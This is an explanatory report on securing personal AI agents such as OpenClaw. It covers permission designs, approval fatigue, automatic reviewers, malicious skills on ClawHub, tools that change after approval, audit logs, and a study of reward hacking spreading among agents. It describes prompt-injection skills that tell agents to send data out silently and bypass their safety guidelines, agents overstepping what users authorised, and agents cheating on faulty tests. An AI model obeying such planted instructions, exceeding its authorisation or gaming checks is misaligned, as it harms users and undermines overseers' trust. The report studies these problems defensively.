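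Passwords need different treatment because the agent has to use them. An OpenClaw agent can request a missing password mid-task. The operator types it into a protected store, and the model receives only an encrypted placeholder. If the owner has switched on the right proxy, OpenClaw inserts the real password into outgoing requests, but only those to listed addresses. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as a general permission called "Visible", which lets an agent refer to something without reading its contents. Lu, Wang and colleagues assume that every agent will eventually turn malicious, so they want to keep all important credentials out of its context.

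OpenClaw concludes that "A fully compromised agent context holds nothing worth exfiltrating", but the context can still contain your mail.

ClawLess has another rule that depends on what the agent has already done. Once an agent has read a sensitive file, the system stops it from sending anything out:

Read ∈ P(file, Agent, t) ⇒ □ ¬ Write ∈ P(outgoing connection, Agent)

Here P is the set of permissions, t is the time of the reading, and □ means "always from then on". The rule stops an agent from sending data out once it has read private data, which blocks the theft that Willison's lethal trifecta describes. It would also cut the Lyon errand short if your mail counts as sensitive, because the agent couldn't contact the hotel after reading Ana's message. The errand therefore needs an exception that lets the agent send the dates but no other private data, and writing that exception is most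 of the difficulty.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes an agent's permission rules and ordinary code enforces them. Each rule names a tool and the values it may take. For example, a rule can allow posting to Slack only when the recipient is "alice". The code blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first set of rules permits only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent mail and posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes wider rules.

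A solver, a program that checks logical statements, then works out whether the new rules would permit anything that the old ones didn't. Narrower rules take effect immediately, and wider ones need approval. One of the recent emails contains an order to forward the inbox to an attacker. The model that writes the rules may follow that order and allow the agent to send mail, but the solver still flags the added permission.

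On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. Only 6 per cent of Progent's rule changes needed approval. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every change that widened the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. The agent used GPT-4o, now an old model, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to newer ones. In a further test with Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most attacks on its own, the share of successful attacks fell from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent.

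CaMeL, a design from Google researchers, goes further by keeping untrusted text out of planning. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and another reads untrusted material but has no tools. A program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call. The planner therefore has to write code to handle tool outputs it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the planner needs a description of each tool's output in advance to work reasonably well. Those descriptions only have to be written once, but Alice's to-do list is a harder problem because the instructions the plan needs are inside the untrusted email.

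Approval has to cover exactly what runs, or an agent can get one command approved and execute another. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a design that ties each approval to the exact bytes of the action and lets the agent use it only once. The full design, which also separates planning from execution, cut attack success from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent on 313 cases, but it refused 11.1 per cent of legitimate actions. OpenClaw binds its approvals in a similar way and refuses to issue one when it can't determine exactly what a command will do.

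OpenAI (2026) combines several of these methods when its own staff use Codex, its coding agent. Credentials stay in the operating system's protected store, and Codex needs approval to contact an unfamiliar address. Administrators set requirements that individual users can't override. Someone running an assistant at home is both user and administrator, so nobody else can stop them from loosening a rule they find inconvenient.

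### When people approve each action

Most of these designs ask a person whenever an agent needs more access. Claude Code's users approved 93 per cent of such requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97 per cent. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed, so they are willing to refuse when asked about something they care about.

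Anthropic then tested directly whether people pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, gave them coding work, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so 13.6 per cent may underestimate how often people refuse in ordinary use. The decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, and it is good evidence of approval fatigue.

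One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. Claude Code's sandbox reduced prompts by 84 per cent. Another remedy is to make the prompts more informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what would happen. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

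People might do better by setting rules in advance, when they aren't in a hurry. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and the rest chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and access to private information.

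The rule-writers did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that got through in their group. The categories were also so broad that "never send" would have blocked the reply to Ana, while "allow" would have let the agent write to anyone. Approving each action probably looks better here than it would in daily life, because 18 prompts are too few to wear many people down.

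### Automatic reviewers

Auto mode in Claude Code has another model approve or block the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and any action it flags gets a slower check that uses reasoning.

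This reviewer stopped about 83 per cent of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. That figure comes from only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent. The reviewer also blocked about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands, measured on 10,000 real tool calls. In the later study with paid testers, auto mode stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

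Even a good reviewer is likely to let a risky action through if an agent attempts enough of them. Suppose an agent attempts ten risky actions and the reviewer stops each with probability 0.83, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all ten is 0.83^10, or about 16 per cent, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 84 per cent. To reduce that chance to below 10 per cent, the reviewer would have to stop about 99 per cent of risky actions.

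Real actions aren't independent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for consent. A reviewer that reads too much into one sentence will probably do so for the next nine actions as well. If all ten stand or fall together, the chance that any passes is only 17 per cent, but in that case they all do. (The average number that pass is 1.7 either way.)

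Retries increase the risk. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the job, which may give the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. Auto mode limits retries by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

A better reviewer can't solve the problem of mistaken consent alone. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automatic reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on deliberately vague requests. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Overall, the three reviewers approved between 54 and 93 per cent of the actions that went too far, and switching to stronger models didn't reliably help. Of 143 actions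 that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read.

When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the limits, the reviewers' miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8 and 26 per cent, and they wrongly blocked fewer legitimate actions. Some errors remained because Codex's reviewer also weighs how much harm an action could do, and it sometimes approved actions it had rated as poorly authorised. In 384 complete reruns with the limits stated, the agents never proposed an action outside them. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25 to 94 per cent for Claude Code and from 34 to 99 per cent for Codex.

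So clear limits can make an agent more useful, at least when it would otherwise have to guess. But the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would have to think of them on their own. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user actually asked for. A reviewer can't learn about the €400 from a request to "sort out Lyon".

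### What restriction costs a general assistant

The usual objection to narrow permissions is that they defeat the purpose of a general assistant. *SemaClaw* (2026) agrees that requiring approval for every tool call "would make the agent unusable in practice", and requires it only for tools that reach outside the agent's own system. That reduces the number of prompts but doesn't fully answer the objection, because people want a general assistant partly for errands they can't specify in advance, and nobody can list the permissions for those.

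In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much access five defences leave open and how many tasks fail because of them. For each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, they generated tool calls that the task didn't need and submitted them to each defence. They weighted the calls by harm, so that an irreversible payment to a stranger counted 27 times as much as an unnecessary look at a file. The results below are for defences that used Claude Sonnet 5 to make their decisions.

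| Defence | Unneeded access left open, weighted by harm | Change in tasks completed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant, which predicts the user's decision on each call | 8.1% | −11.3 |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | −21.6 |
| Progent | 10.3% | 0.0 |
| AC4A, which writes one set of permissions per task | 11.1% | −35.1 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | −3.4 |

The top four leave open too similar an amount of access to rank, yet the share of tasks lost ranges from none to more than a third. This suggests that a given gain in security doesn't reduce usefulness by a fixed amount. The loss also varies with the model, and CaMeL lost only 4.1 points when it ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Auto mode left much more access open, but it is designed to stop dangerous actions, not harmless ones that the task doesn't need.

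Sharma and colleagues also wrote exact rules from the benchmark's answer key. These rules left open 0.2 per cent of the unneeded access and allowed 91 per cent of the calls that a typical task required. Permissions can therefore be tight and still allow useful work when someone knows what the task needs. The defences fall short mainly because they rely on guesses about those needs.

Predicting permissions from the request alone can leave an agent without access it needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared permissions set for a whole job role with permissions predicted for each task. Role limits removed 27.9 per cent of the risk-weighted access, and adding task limits raised that to 84.4 per cent. But 23 of the 100 test tasks lost a permission they needed, while Noyan's standard for practical use was fewer than 10. The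 tasks were synthetic, and an agent that could ask for missing permissions would have completed some of those 23.

Training may reduce the need to guess. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to use no more authority than a task required. It completed 98 per cent of test runs safely, up from 64 per cent. Training doesn't enforce limits, though, so it can only supplement rules in code.

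*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test on everyday errands. It tested Fo, a commercial assistant made by the researchers' employer, Wajo, in a simulated world of shops, clinics and people who answer email. Fo completed 71 per cent of errands with its guardrails on and 70 per cent with them off. It did nothing the user hadn't agreed to in 94 per cent of trap runs with the guardrails on and 88 per cent with them off.

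OpenClaw completed 42 per cent of the errands and handled 74 per cent of the traps, but it had fewer tools, and Wajo designed the test. The comparison of Fo with itself is more informative, and suggests that checks at the moment of sending or paying can have very little downside. Fo kept broad access throughout, though, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of taking that access away.

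To settle the objection, researchers would have to test real people's errands, because a benchmark's author knows in advance what each task needs. They could recruit people who already use an assistant and randomly assign each new errand either broad inherited access or access granted for that errand alone, keeping the model and tools the same. They would record whether the agent finished, how long the user spent answering its questions, and whether it did anything the user hadn't agreed to. Detecting a fall in completion from 70 to 65 per cent would take about 1,400 errands in each group, and more if a few heavy users supplied most of them. The study should also run for months, since people who read every question in the first week may have stopped by the tenth.

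If narrow access prevented few errands and took up only a minute or two of the user's time a day, the objection would fail for most users. Errands whose needs only become clear halfway through, like Alice's to-do list, deserve the closest attention. If narrow access failed mainly on those, and asking the user didn't solve the problem, people who want a general assistant would have a good reason to accept broader access, at least to accounts where a mistake is easy to undo.

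## Extensions, outside services and other agents

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they don't determine whose instructions it follows. An agent allowed to buy only one train ticket can still buy the wrong one because a skill steers it toward a ticket that earns the skill's author a commission. Most agents take in code and text from strangers through skills, connected services and the work of other agents. Securing each agent is therefore enough only if its limits make bad material harmless, or if somebody checks the material first.

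### Why checking a skill's code isn't enough

In ordinary malicious software, the harm is in the code. A skill also contains written instructions, and the harm can come from the combination of the two. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing PowerPoint files whose instructions tell the agent to always run a backup script on the finished presentation. The script sends whatever file it receives to a fixed web address. The backup step looks sensible in the instructions, and many legitimate skills include upload code, so someone who read only one of the two could miss that the skill sends every presentation the user edits to a stranger.

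The harmful code may be outside the package. In the largest campaign on ClawHub, the skills had a professional-looking "Prerequisites" section that sent people to another site to install the malware.

The security company Snyk looked for both malicious code and prompt injection in agent skills. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, reports 76 confirmed malicious skills. All of them contained malicious code patterns, and 91 per cent also used prompt injection, which prepares the agent to accept code that a person would probably reject. A good code check might have caught all 76, but the sample may be missing skills that do harm through text alone, because they are harder to recognise and confirm.

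### The malicious skills on ClawHub

In January 2026, Chang and colleagues tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" with Cisco's new skill scanner, which produced nine security findings, two of them critical. The skill contained instructions for the assistant to silently send data to a server the skill's author controlled, and to bypass its own safety guidelines so that it wouldn't ask first. Someone had inflated the skill's ranking to first in the registry. The test showed that OpenClaw would run such a skill, but didn't measure how many people had lost data to it.

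Koi, another security company, then audited every skill on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. The Hacker News (2026) reported that those 335 used fake prerequisites to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and files from Macs. Some skills used slightly misspelled versions of the name of ClawHub's command-line tool. Misleading names were still a problem in June, when *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) described listings that looked official.

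Later surveys covered many more skills. The last row below comes from *ClawHub Security Signals* by Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip maker NVIDIA. They used the registry's own automated verdicts.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 February | Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| 3 February | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, some from another directory | 76 | 1.9% |
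| 16 February | Koi | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| 20 April | Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

Much of the variation in the last column must come from how each team collected skills and what it counted as malicious, since the first two counts are from the same week and differ sixfold. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a still higher count from the security company Antiy, of at least 1,184 malicious skills by 5 February. The share of malicious skills probably fell, because the registry grew enormously and its operators removed many of the early skills, but the size of the fall is unknown.

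The counts are more consistent in showing that a few publishers were responsible. Antiy traced the 1,184 skills it counted to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Zhao and colleagues found that two publishers accounted for 88 per cent of their 627. Publishing required only a text file and an account more than a week old, with no identity check, so one person could publish skills in bulk with little effort or expense.

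None of these surveys counted victims. Download figures are a poor substitute because attackers can inflate them. They could have inflated the 1.7 million downloads that TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports for one family of malicious skills.

### What ClawHub introduced and how much it catches

ClawHub had no automated scanning at first. According to *SoK* (2026), OpenClaw initially responded by partnering with VirusTotal, which combines the results of about seventy antivirus engines. VirusTotal compares each skill's fingerprint with known malware, uses a language model to analyse what the code does, and scans published skills again every day. OpenClaw called this "not a silver bullet". ClawHub added its own review, ClawScan, and began blocking downloads of skills marked malicious. In June it announced that NVIDIA's SkillSpector would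 also check all skills.

Koc and colleagues describe a process in which one scanner checks a skill's code and text for dangerous patterns, VirusTotal checks for malware, and SkillSpector checks for risky instructions and excessive authority. A language model then uses their results and information about the publisher to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. The process also produces a "skill card" that documents the skill. Digital signing, which would let an installer confirm who published a skill and that nobody had altered it, was still only a proposal.

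The scanners rarely agree. Of the 206 skills judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Fifty had no flag from any scanner, and for these ClawScan relied on other evidence, such as the publisher's record. The scanners disagree partly because they are designed to look for different things, which is a good argument for using all of them.

ClawScan's middle verdict, "suspicious", is harder to use because it covers 37.8 per cent of all skills, including a television remote control by a known OpenClaw maintainer. Blocking every suspicious skill would remove more than a third of the registry. Warning about each one would probably lead people to ignore the warnings, just as Claude Code's users came to approve nearly every permission prompt.

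*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports the best independent test of the scanners. Two reviewers with software security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. The pattern scanner caught 22 per cent of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, VirusTotal caught 25 per cent and a scanner based on a language model caught 61 per cent. The reviewers would have flagged about 24 per cent of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

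The reviewers flagged any definite concern, such as poor handling of private data, so these figures aren't catch rates for malware. VirusTotal may do much better on the known malware it was built to find. The results apply only to a pool of 276 skills whose files Xiong and Zhang could match exactly to an archive from March. Still, they show that a clean result from one scanner is weak evidence that a careful person would be comfortable installing the skill.

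Even the best of these scanners would create a lot of work. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious, and the model-based scanner catches 61 per cent of them but wrongly flags 19 per cent of the rest, its error rate in the study. It would catch 61 malicious skills and flag about 1,850 harmless ones, so only about 3 per cent of its warnings would be correct. A person would have to check about 1,900 skills to find the 61, and the other 39 malicious skills would get through.

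Actual attacks also got past security checks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub's checks hadn't blocked between February and May. ClawHub deleted the skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes how testers got malicious skills past the scanners of ClawHub, Cisco and skills.sh, a directory of skills for several agents. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that late in the year, one fake skill was still listed on skills.sh after passing three scans.

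Removal seems to work better than detection. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues found could still be identified in the registry, and all 23 were labelled malicious or suspicious. Removing or labelling malicious skills protects later users, but people whose passwords had already been stolen had to change them.

### Tools that change after approval

This vetting is less reliable for remote services, because what the agent uses is often not what the reviewer checked. Many agents reach these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server sends the agent a list of tools with descriptions in ordinary language, which the model uses to decide when and how to call each tool. The operator of a remote server can change what a tool does or rewrite its description at any time. For example, after you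 approve a calendar tool, the operator could add an instruction to its description to include your contacts with every request.

This matters even if the operator isn't malicious. ClawHub's *RADAAR* page describes a plugin for managing social media accounts that forwards requests for all 94 of its tools to the company's MCP server. That's a normal way to build an online service, but a reviewer of the plugin mostly sees the code that forwards requests and has to take the company's word for what happens afterwards.

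A local tool can be pinned to one version. The installer computes a fingerprint of the files, a short string that changes if even one byte changes, and won't run anything that doesn't match. The publisher then can't alter the tool unless the owner accepts a new version. Pinning would have helped against the attackers in TechRadar's August report, who copied existing skills and added malicious code later. But it also delays security fixes until the owner accepts them, and many OpenClaw users were slow to update.

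Pinning also fails if the tool fetches its instructions from elsewhere. In a demonstration described in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026), a security firm got a harmless-looking skill through every check and then replaced the content behind a link in it. Moltbook's own skill also relies on remote content, though for an innocent purpose. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, it checks for a new version on each periodic run and downloads fresh instructions from Moltbook's server, so whoever controls that server could redirect every agent that uses the skill. They found remote dependencies of this kind in 2.9 per cent of ClawHub's skills but 21 per cent of the confirmed malicious ones. Requiring skills to include all their instructions would therefore inconvenience few honest publishers and close a route that attackers use.

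A benign, audited and pinned connector can still deliver hostile text. For example, a mail connector that works perfectly will pass an attacker's email to the agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7 per cent of ClawHub's skills fetched content from third parties, as did 9 of the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. An audit cannot be relied on to catch hostile text in such content, because the attacker may not write it until months later. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) traces how such text can enter an agent's context, lead to an action, persist in its memory and then affect other systems. Protection therefore has to come from limits on what the agent may do after reading the text.

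Those limits don't catch everything either. One of Unit 42's five skills gave financial advice and fetched a list of products from its publisher's server each time it ran. The agent recommended whatever was on the list, through links that earned the publisher a commission. The skill stayed within its permissions, because the user had installed it to give advice.

### When agents copy one another

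Another of the five skills instructed many agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. The operator then bought a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' activity for real demand and pay too much. A spending limit would have capped each owner's loss, but the possible loss to outsiders depended on how many agents took part, which no single owner could control.

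In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up reward hacking just from seeing one another's work, without an organiser. Reward hacking here means cheating to pass an automated check. Agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to tailor the code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round.

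In the main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. A third of the agents in these teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, so nobody had to plant the first cheat. A further experiment traced this early cheating to a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

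Some agents copied cheats even when a reviewer had rejected them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works as a kind of permission, but it also shows agents a method, since every honest solution failed. The method explains the copying of rejected cheats more easily than permission does.

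Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. This comparison alone would be weak evidence of copying because Vaid didn't assign the later cheaters at random, but the experiments that changed only what agents saw also support copying as the explanation.

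Cheating did not always spread. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any experiment, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12 per cent after three rounds. Warnings were less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, when 82 per cent of agents still cheated, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

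These results are the clearest evidence that securing each agent separately isn't enough. No attacker had hijacked the agents, and they used only the tools they were supposed to use. A sandbox wouldn't have blocked anything, and narrower permissions wouldn't have helped, because the agents cheated by writing code, which was their task. The results also weaken risk estimates that treat agents' failures as independent, since one failure made others much more likely.

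The controls that would help are in the shared system. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Handing the work to a new agent may also help. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, against 32 per cent of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39 and 32 per cent. But all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the figures can't be used to predict how often agents on a forum such as Moltbook would copy a scam or a leaked password.

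### Open registries, reviewed registries and closed stores

An open registry lets anyone publish skills, perhaps after automatic checks. In a reviewed registry, people approve each skill before it goes live. In a closed store, the platform's owner decides what users may install and allows no other source.

| | Open registry | Reviewed registry | Closed store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Depends on scanners and quick removal | Reviewers can judge purpose as well as code | The owner can block unapproved software, but may vet it badly |
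| Speed | Minutes or hours | Limited by the number of reviewers | Set by the owner |
| Who is shut out | Few people before publication | Publishers whom reviewers reject or never reach | Anyone the owner refuses, including competitors |

Some evidence suggests that review makes skills safer, but it is weak. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, while 13.4 per cent of all the skills they analysed had at least one. But their skills.sh sample included only popular skills, while their ClawHub sample included nearly everything in that directory, and they warn against comparing the two directly. Popular skills on ClawHub might also have had far fewer critical problems than the average there.

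Closed stores don't guarantee safety. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which found that vetting was weak and that developers could change a skill's behaviour on their own servers after approval. A store's owner can remove a bad skill everywhere at once, but finds it as hard as anyone else to review a service that runs on another company's computers.

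The strongest argument for openness is how much work review would take. Xiong and Zhang counted 26,229 skills created in March 2026 that were still listed in June, or about 850 a day. At half an hour each, reviewing them would have taken more than fifty people working eight hours every day, not counting updates. A volunteer project couldn't have paid for that in March. It would have had to let a queue build up or accept only publishers it already knew, and the weekend programmers whom Steinberger wants to protect would have waited longest.

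Registries can also slow attackers down without reviewing every skill, by limiting uploads from new accounts. If ClawHub had allowed each new account ten skills until someone reviewed its work, the two publishers behind most of the malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues found would have needed 56 accounts to upload their 552 skills. An attacker can create 56 accounts, but it takes more effort and gives investigators more to notice. Few honest newcomers would reach the limit, and none would have to reveal a legal name.

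To show that an open registry is safe enough, its operators would have to measure how often people install something malicious. They can't work this out from the share of listings that are malicious. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 50 million installations. If 1,000 skills are malicious and each is installed five times before removal, one installation in 10,000 is malicious. If one popular skill then turns malicious in an update that reaches 500,000 installations, the rate rises to about one in 100, although the number of malicious listings has risen only from 1,000 to 1,001.

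Independent testers could submit harmless skills that imitate attacks, without telling the registry's staff which ones. Some should change after approval or fetch their instructions from elsewhere. The testers would record how many of these test skills the registry blocked, how long it took to remove the rest, and how many legitimate skills it delayed. Security experts should also check a random sample of real installations, including skills that no scanner has flagged. If they found nothing malicious in 30,000 installations, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 installations were malicious.

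Outsiders would need a lasting public archive to check the results. But in 2026, while Xiong and Zhang were working on their study, the public history of skill files on the ClawHub registry became inaccessible and the site stopped showing users' comments.

The same tests should also run on a reviewed registry with similar skills, for long enough that attackers adapt to both. If the open registry had nearly as few malicious installations as the reviewed one, the case for keeping it open would be strong, because newcomers could still publish within hours. That would not hold if the open registry achieved this by holding most new skills for human approval, since it would then be a reviewed registry with the same delays.

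## What audit trails can show

When a sandbox, a permission rule or a check on a skill fails, somebody has to work out what the agent did. Suppose a stranger sends an email that gets your agent to reply with your contacts, and you find out two weeks later, when your friends start receiving convincing scam messages. By then the agent has run hundreds of other tasks, and what you can learn about the leak depends almost entirely on what the software recorded at the time.

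A useful record lets an investigator establish which agent acted, for whom, under which permission, on what input and with what result. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that one gap can undermine the rest of the record. If an agent needs your approval before it emails a stranger, but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many other events it contains. The log also needs to include failed attempts, because otherwise it would hide an agent's attempt to evade a policy check by rewording a blocked email and trying again.

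The input matters because a planted instruction and an agent's own misreading can lead to the same action. Li and colleagues warn that the two are hard to tell apart afterwards without a trace of how the agent reached its decision. For permissions, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the identity used for every tool call, since an agent may act with its user's login or its own.

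### How a hash chain exposes changes

Anyone who can write to an ordinary log file can also edit it. A hash chain makes edits detectable. It uses a hash function, H, to compute fingerprints like those that pin a tool to one version, which change whenever the data does. In a chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry, eᵢ, and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here is a chain for the stolen contacts, starting from a fixed value h₀.

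| Entry | Content | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Agent reads new mail | h₁ = H(h₀, e₁) |
| e₂ | Agent sends contacts to a stranger | h₂ = H(h₁, e₂) |
| e₃ | Agent books a train | h₃ = H(h₂, e₃) |

If someone changes "a stranger" to "Ana" in the second entry, the entry no longer matches h₂. If they replace h₂ as well, h₃ no longer matches, because the software computed it from the old h₂. Deleting the second entry also causes a mismatch at h₃.

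But H is public, so an attacker who controls the machine can change the second entry, recompute h₂ and h₃ in a fraction of a second, and leave a chain that passes every check. Signing the entries adds little if the signing key is on the same machine. Detecting the forgery requires someone else to hold a copy of the log, or at least a checkpoint such as the original h₃. The rebuilt chain ends in a different value, which proves that something changed, but a checkpoint alone isn't enough to work out what.

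A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposed defence for robots controlled by language models, suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action in high-risk uses and one per mission in a low-risk simulator. Chaining the entries adds very little delay. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checks each tool call and writes signed, chained records, while a model usually takes at least a second to respond.

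### Entries that were wrong from the start

A hash chain can't reveal that the software wrote a false entry or left one out. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with aider, a coding agent. The researchers added a hash chain to aider's log, then made aider omit one of the model's replies from the log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check all 28 times. A separate ledger, which recorded the traffic between aider and the model from outside, exposed all 28 falsehoods.

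They also found gaps in the logs that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model requested several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the logs looked complete.

Comparing a log with an outside ledger detects more alterations than reading the log carefully. The model that best distinguished altered logs from genuine ones flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the genuine ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered logs and 10 per cent of the genuine ones. Comparison with the ledger, under rules fixed in advance, caught 64 of 66 alterations and found no invented entries in 84 genuine logs. The tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the method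 may work less well for a personal assistant that runs for months across several chat services.

### OpenClaw's logs and its later ledger

In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) examined OpenClaw's code as of 5 March 2026 and found that it kept its audit log in an ordinary directory, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete entries, including evidence against itself. Ge didn't carry out the attack, but Pirch and colleagues' two attacks on logs and security checks both worked against OpenClaw with its sandbox off.

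OpenClaw now also has an audit ledger, kept in a database on the Gateway's machine. According to OpenClaw's *Audit history*, each row records the agent, time, action and outcome code. The ledger never stores prompts, message text, tool inputs or results, attachments, file names, web addresses or command output. By default, it covers agent runs and tool actions. The owner can also turn on records of messages and of who started each run.

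For the stolen contacts, the default ledger would show when your agent started a tool action and that it finished successfully. It wouldn't contain the recipient, the contacts or the stranger's email. The conversation transcript, which OpenClaw stores separately, might contain all three, but it's on the same machine.

Queries return nothing older than 30 days, and the ledger holds at most 100,000 rows. Each tool action takes two rows, so an installation with more than about 1,700 actions a day would fill the ledger in less than 30 days. Thirty days is also a short time for tracing an instruction planted in an agent's memory, which may not take effect for weeks. Pustozerova and colleagues think even six months may be too short to catch a gradual compromise.

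OpenClaw's documentation warns that in its audit ledger "Absence of a row proves nothing", since a crash, a full queue or a plugin that sends messages by its own route can each leave a gap. It also doesn't treat a successful action as proof that anyone authorised it. It describes the ledger as a tool for debugging and review, and advises anyone who needs a complete archive to use an outside system fed by OpenTelemetry, a standard for exporting log data. OpenClaw's *Provenance* adds that these exports can lose data too.

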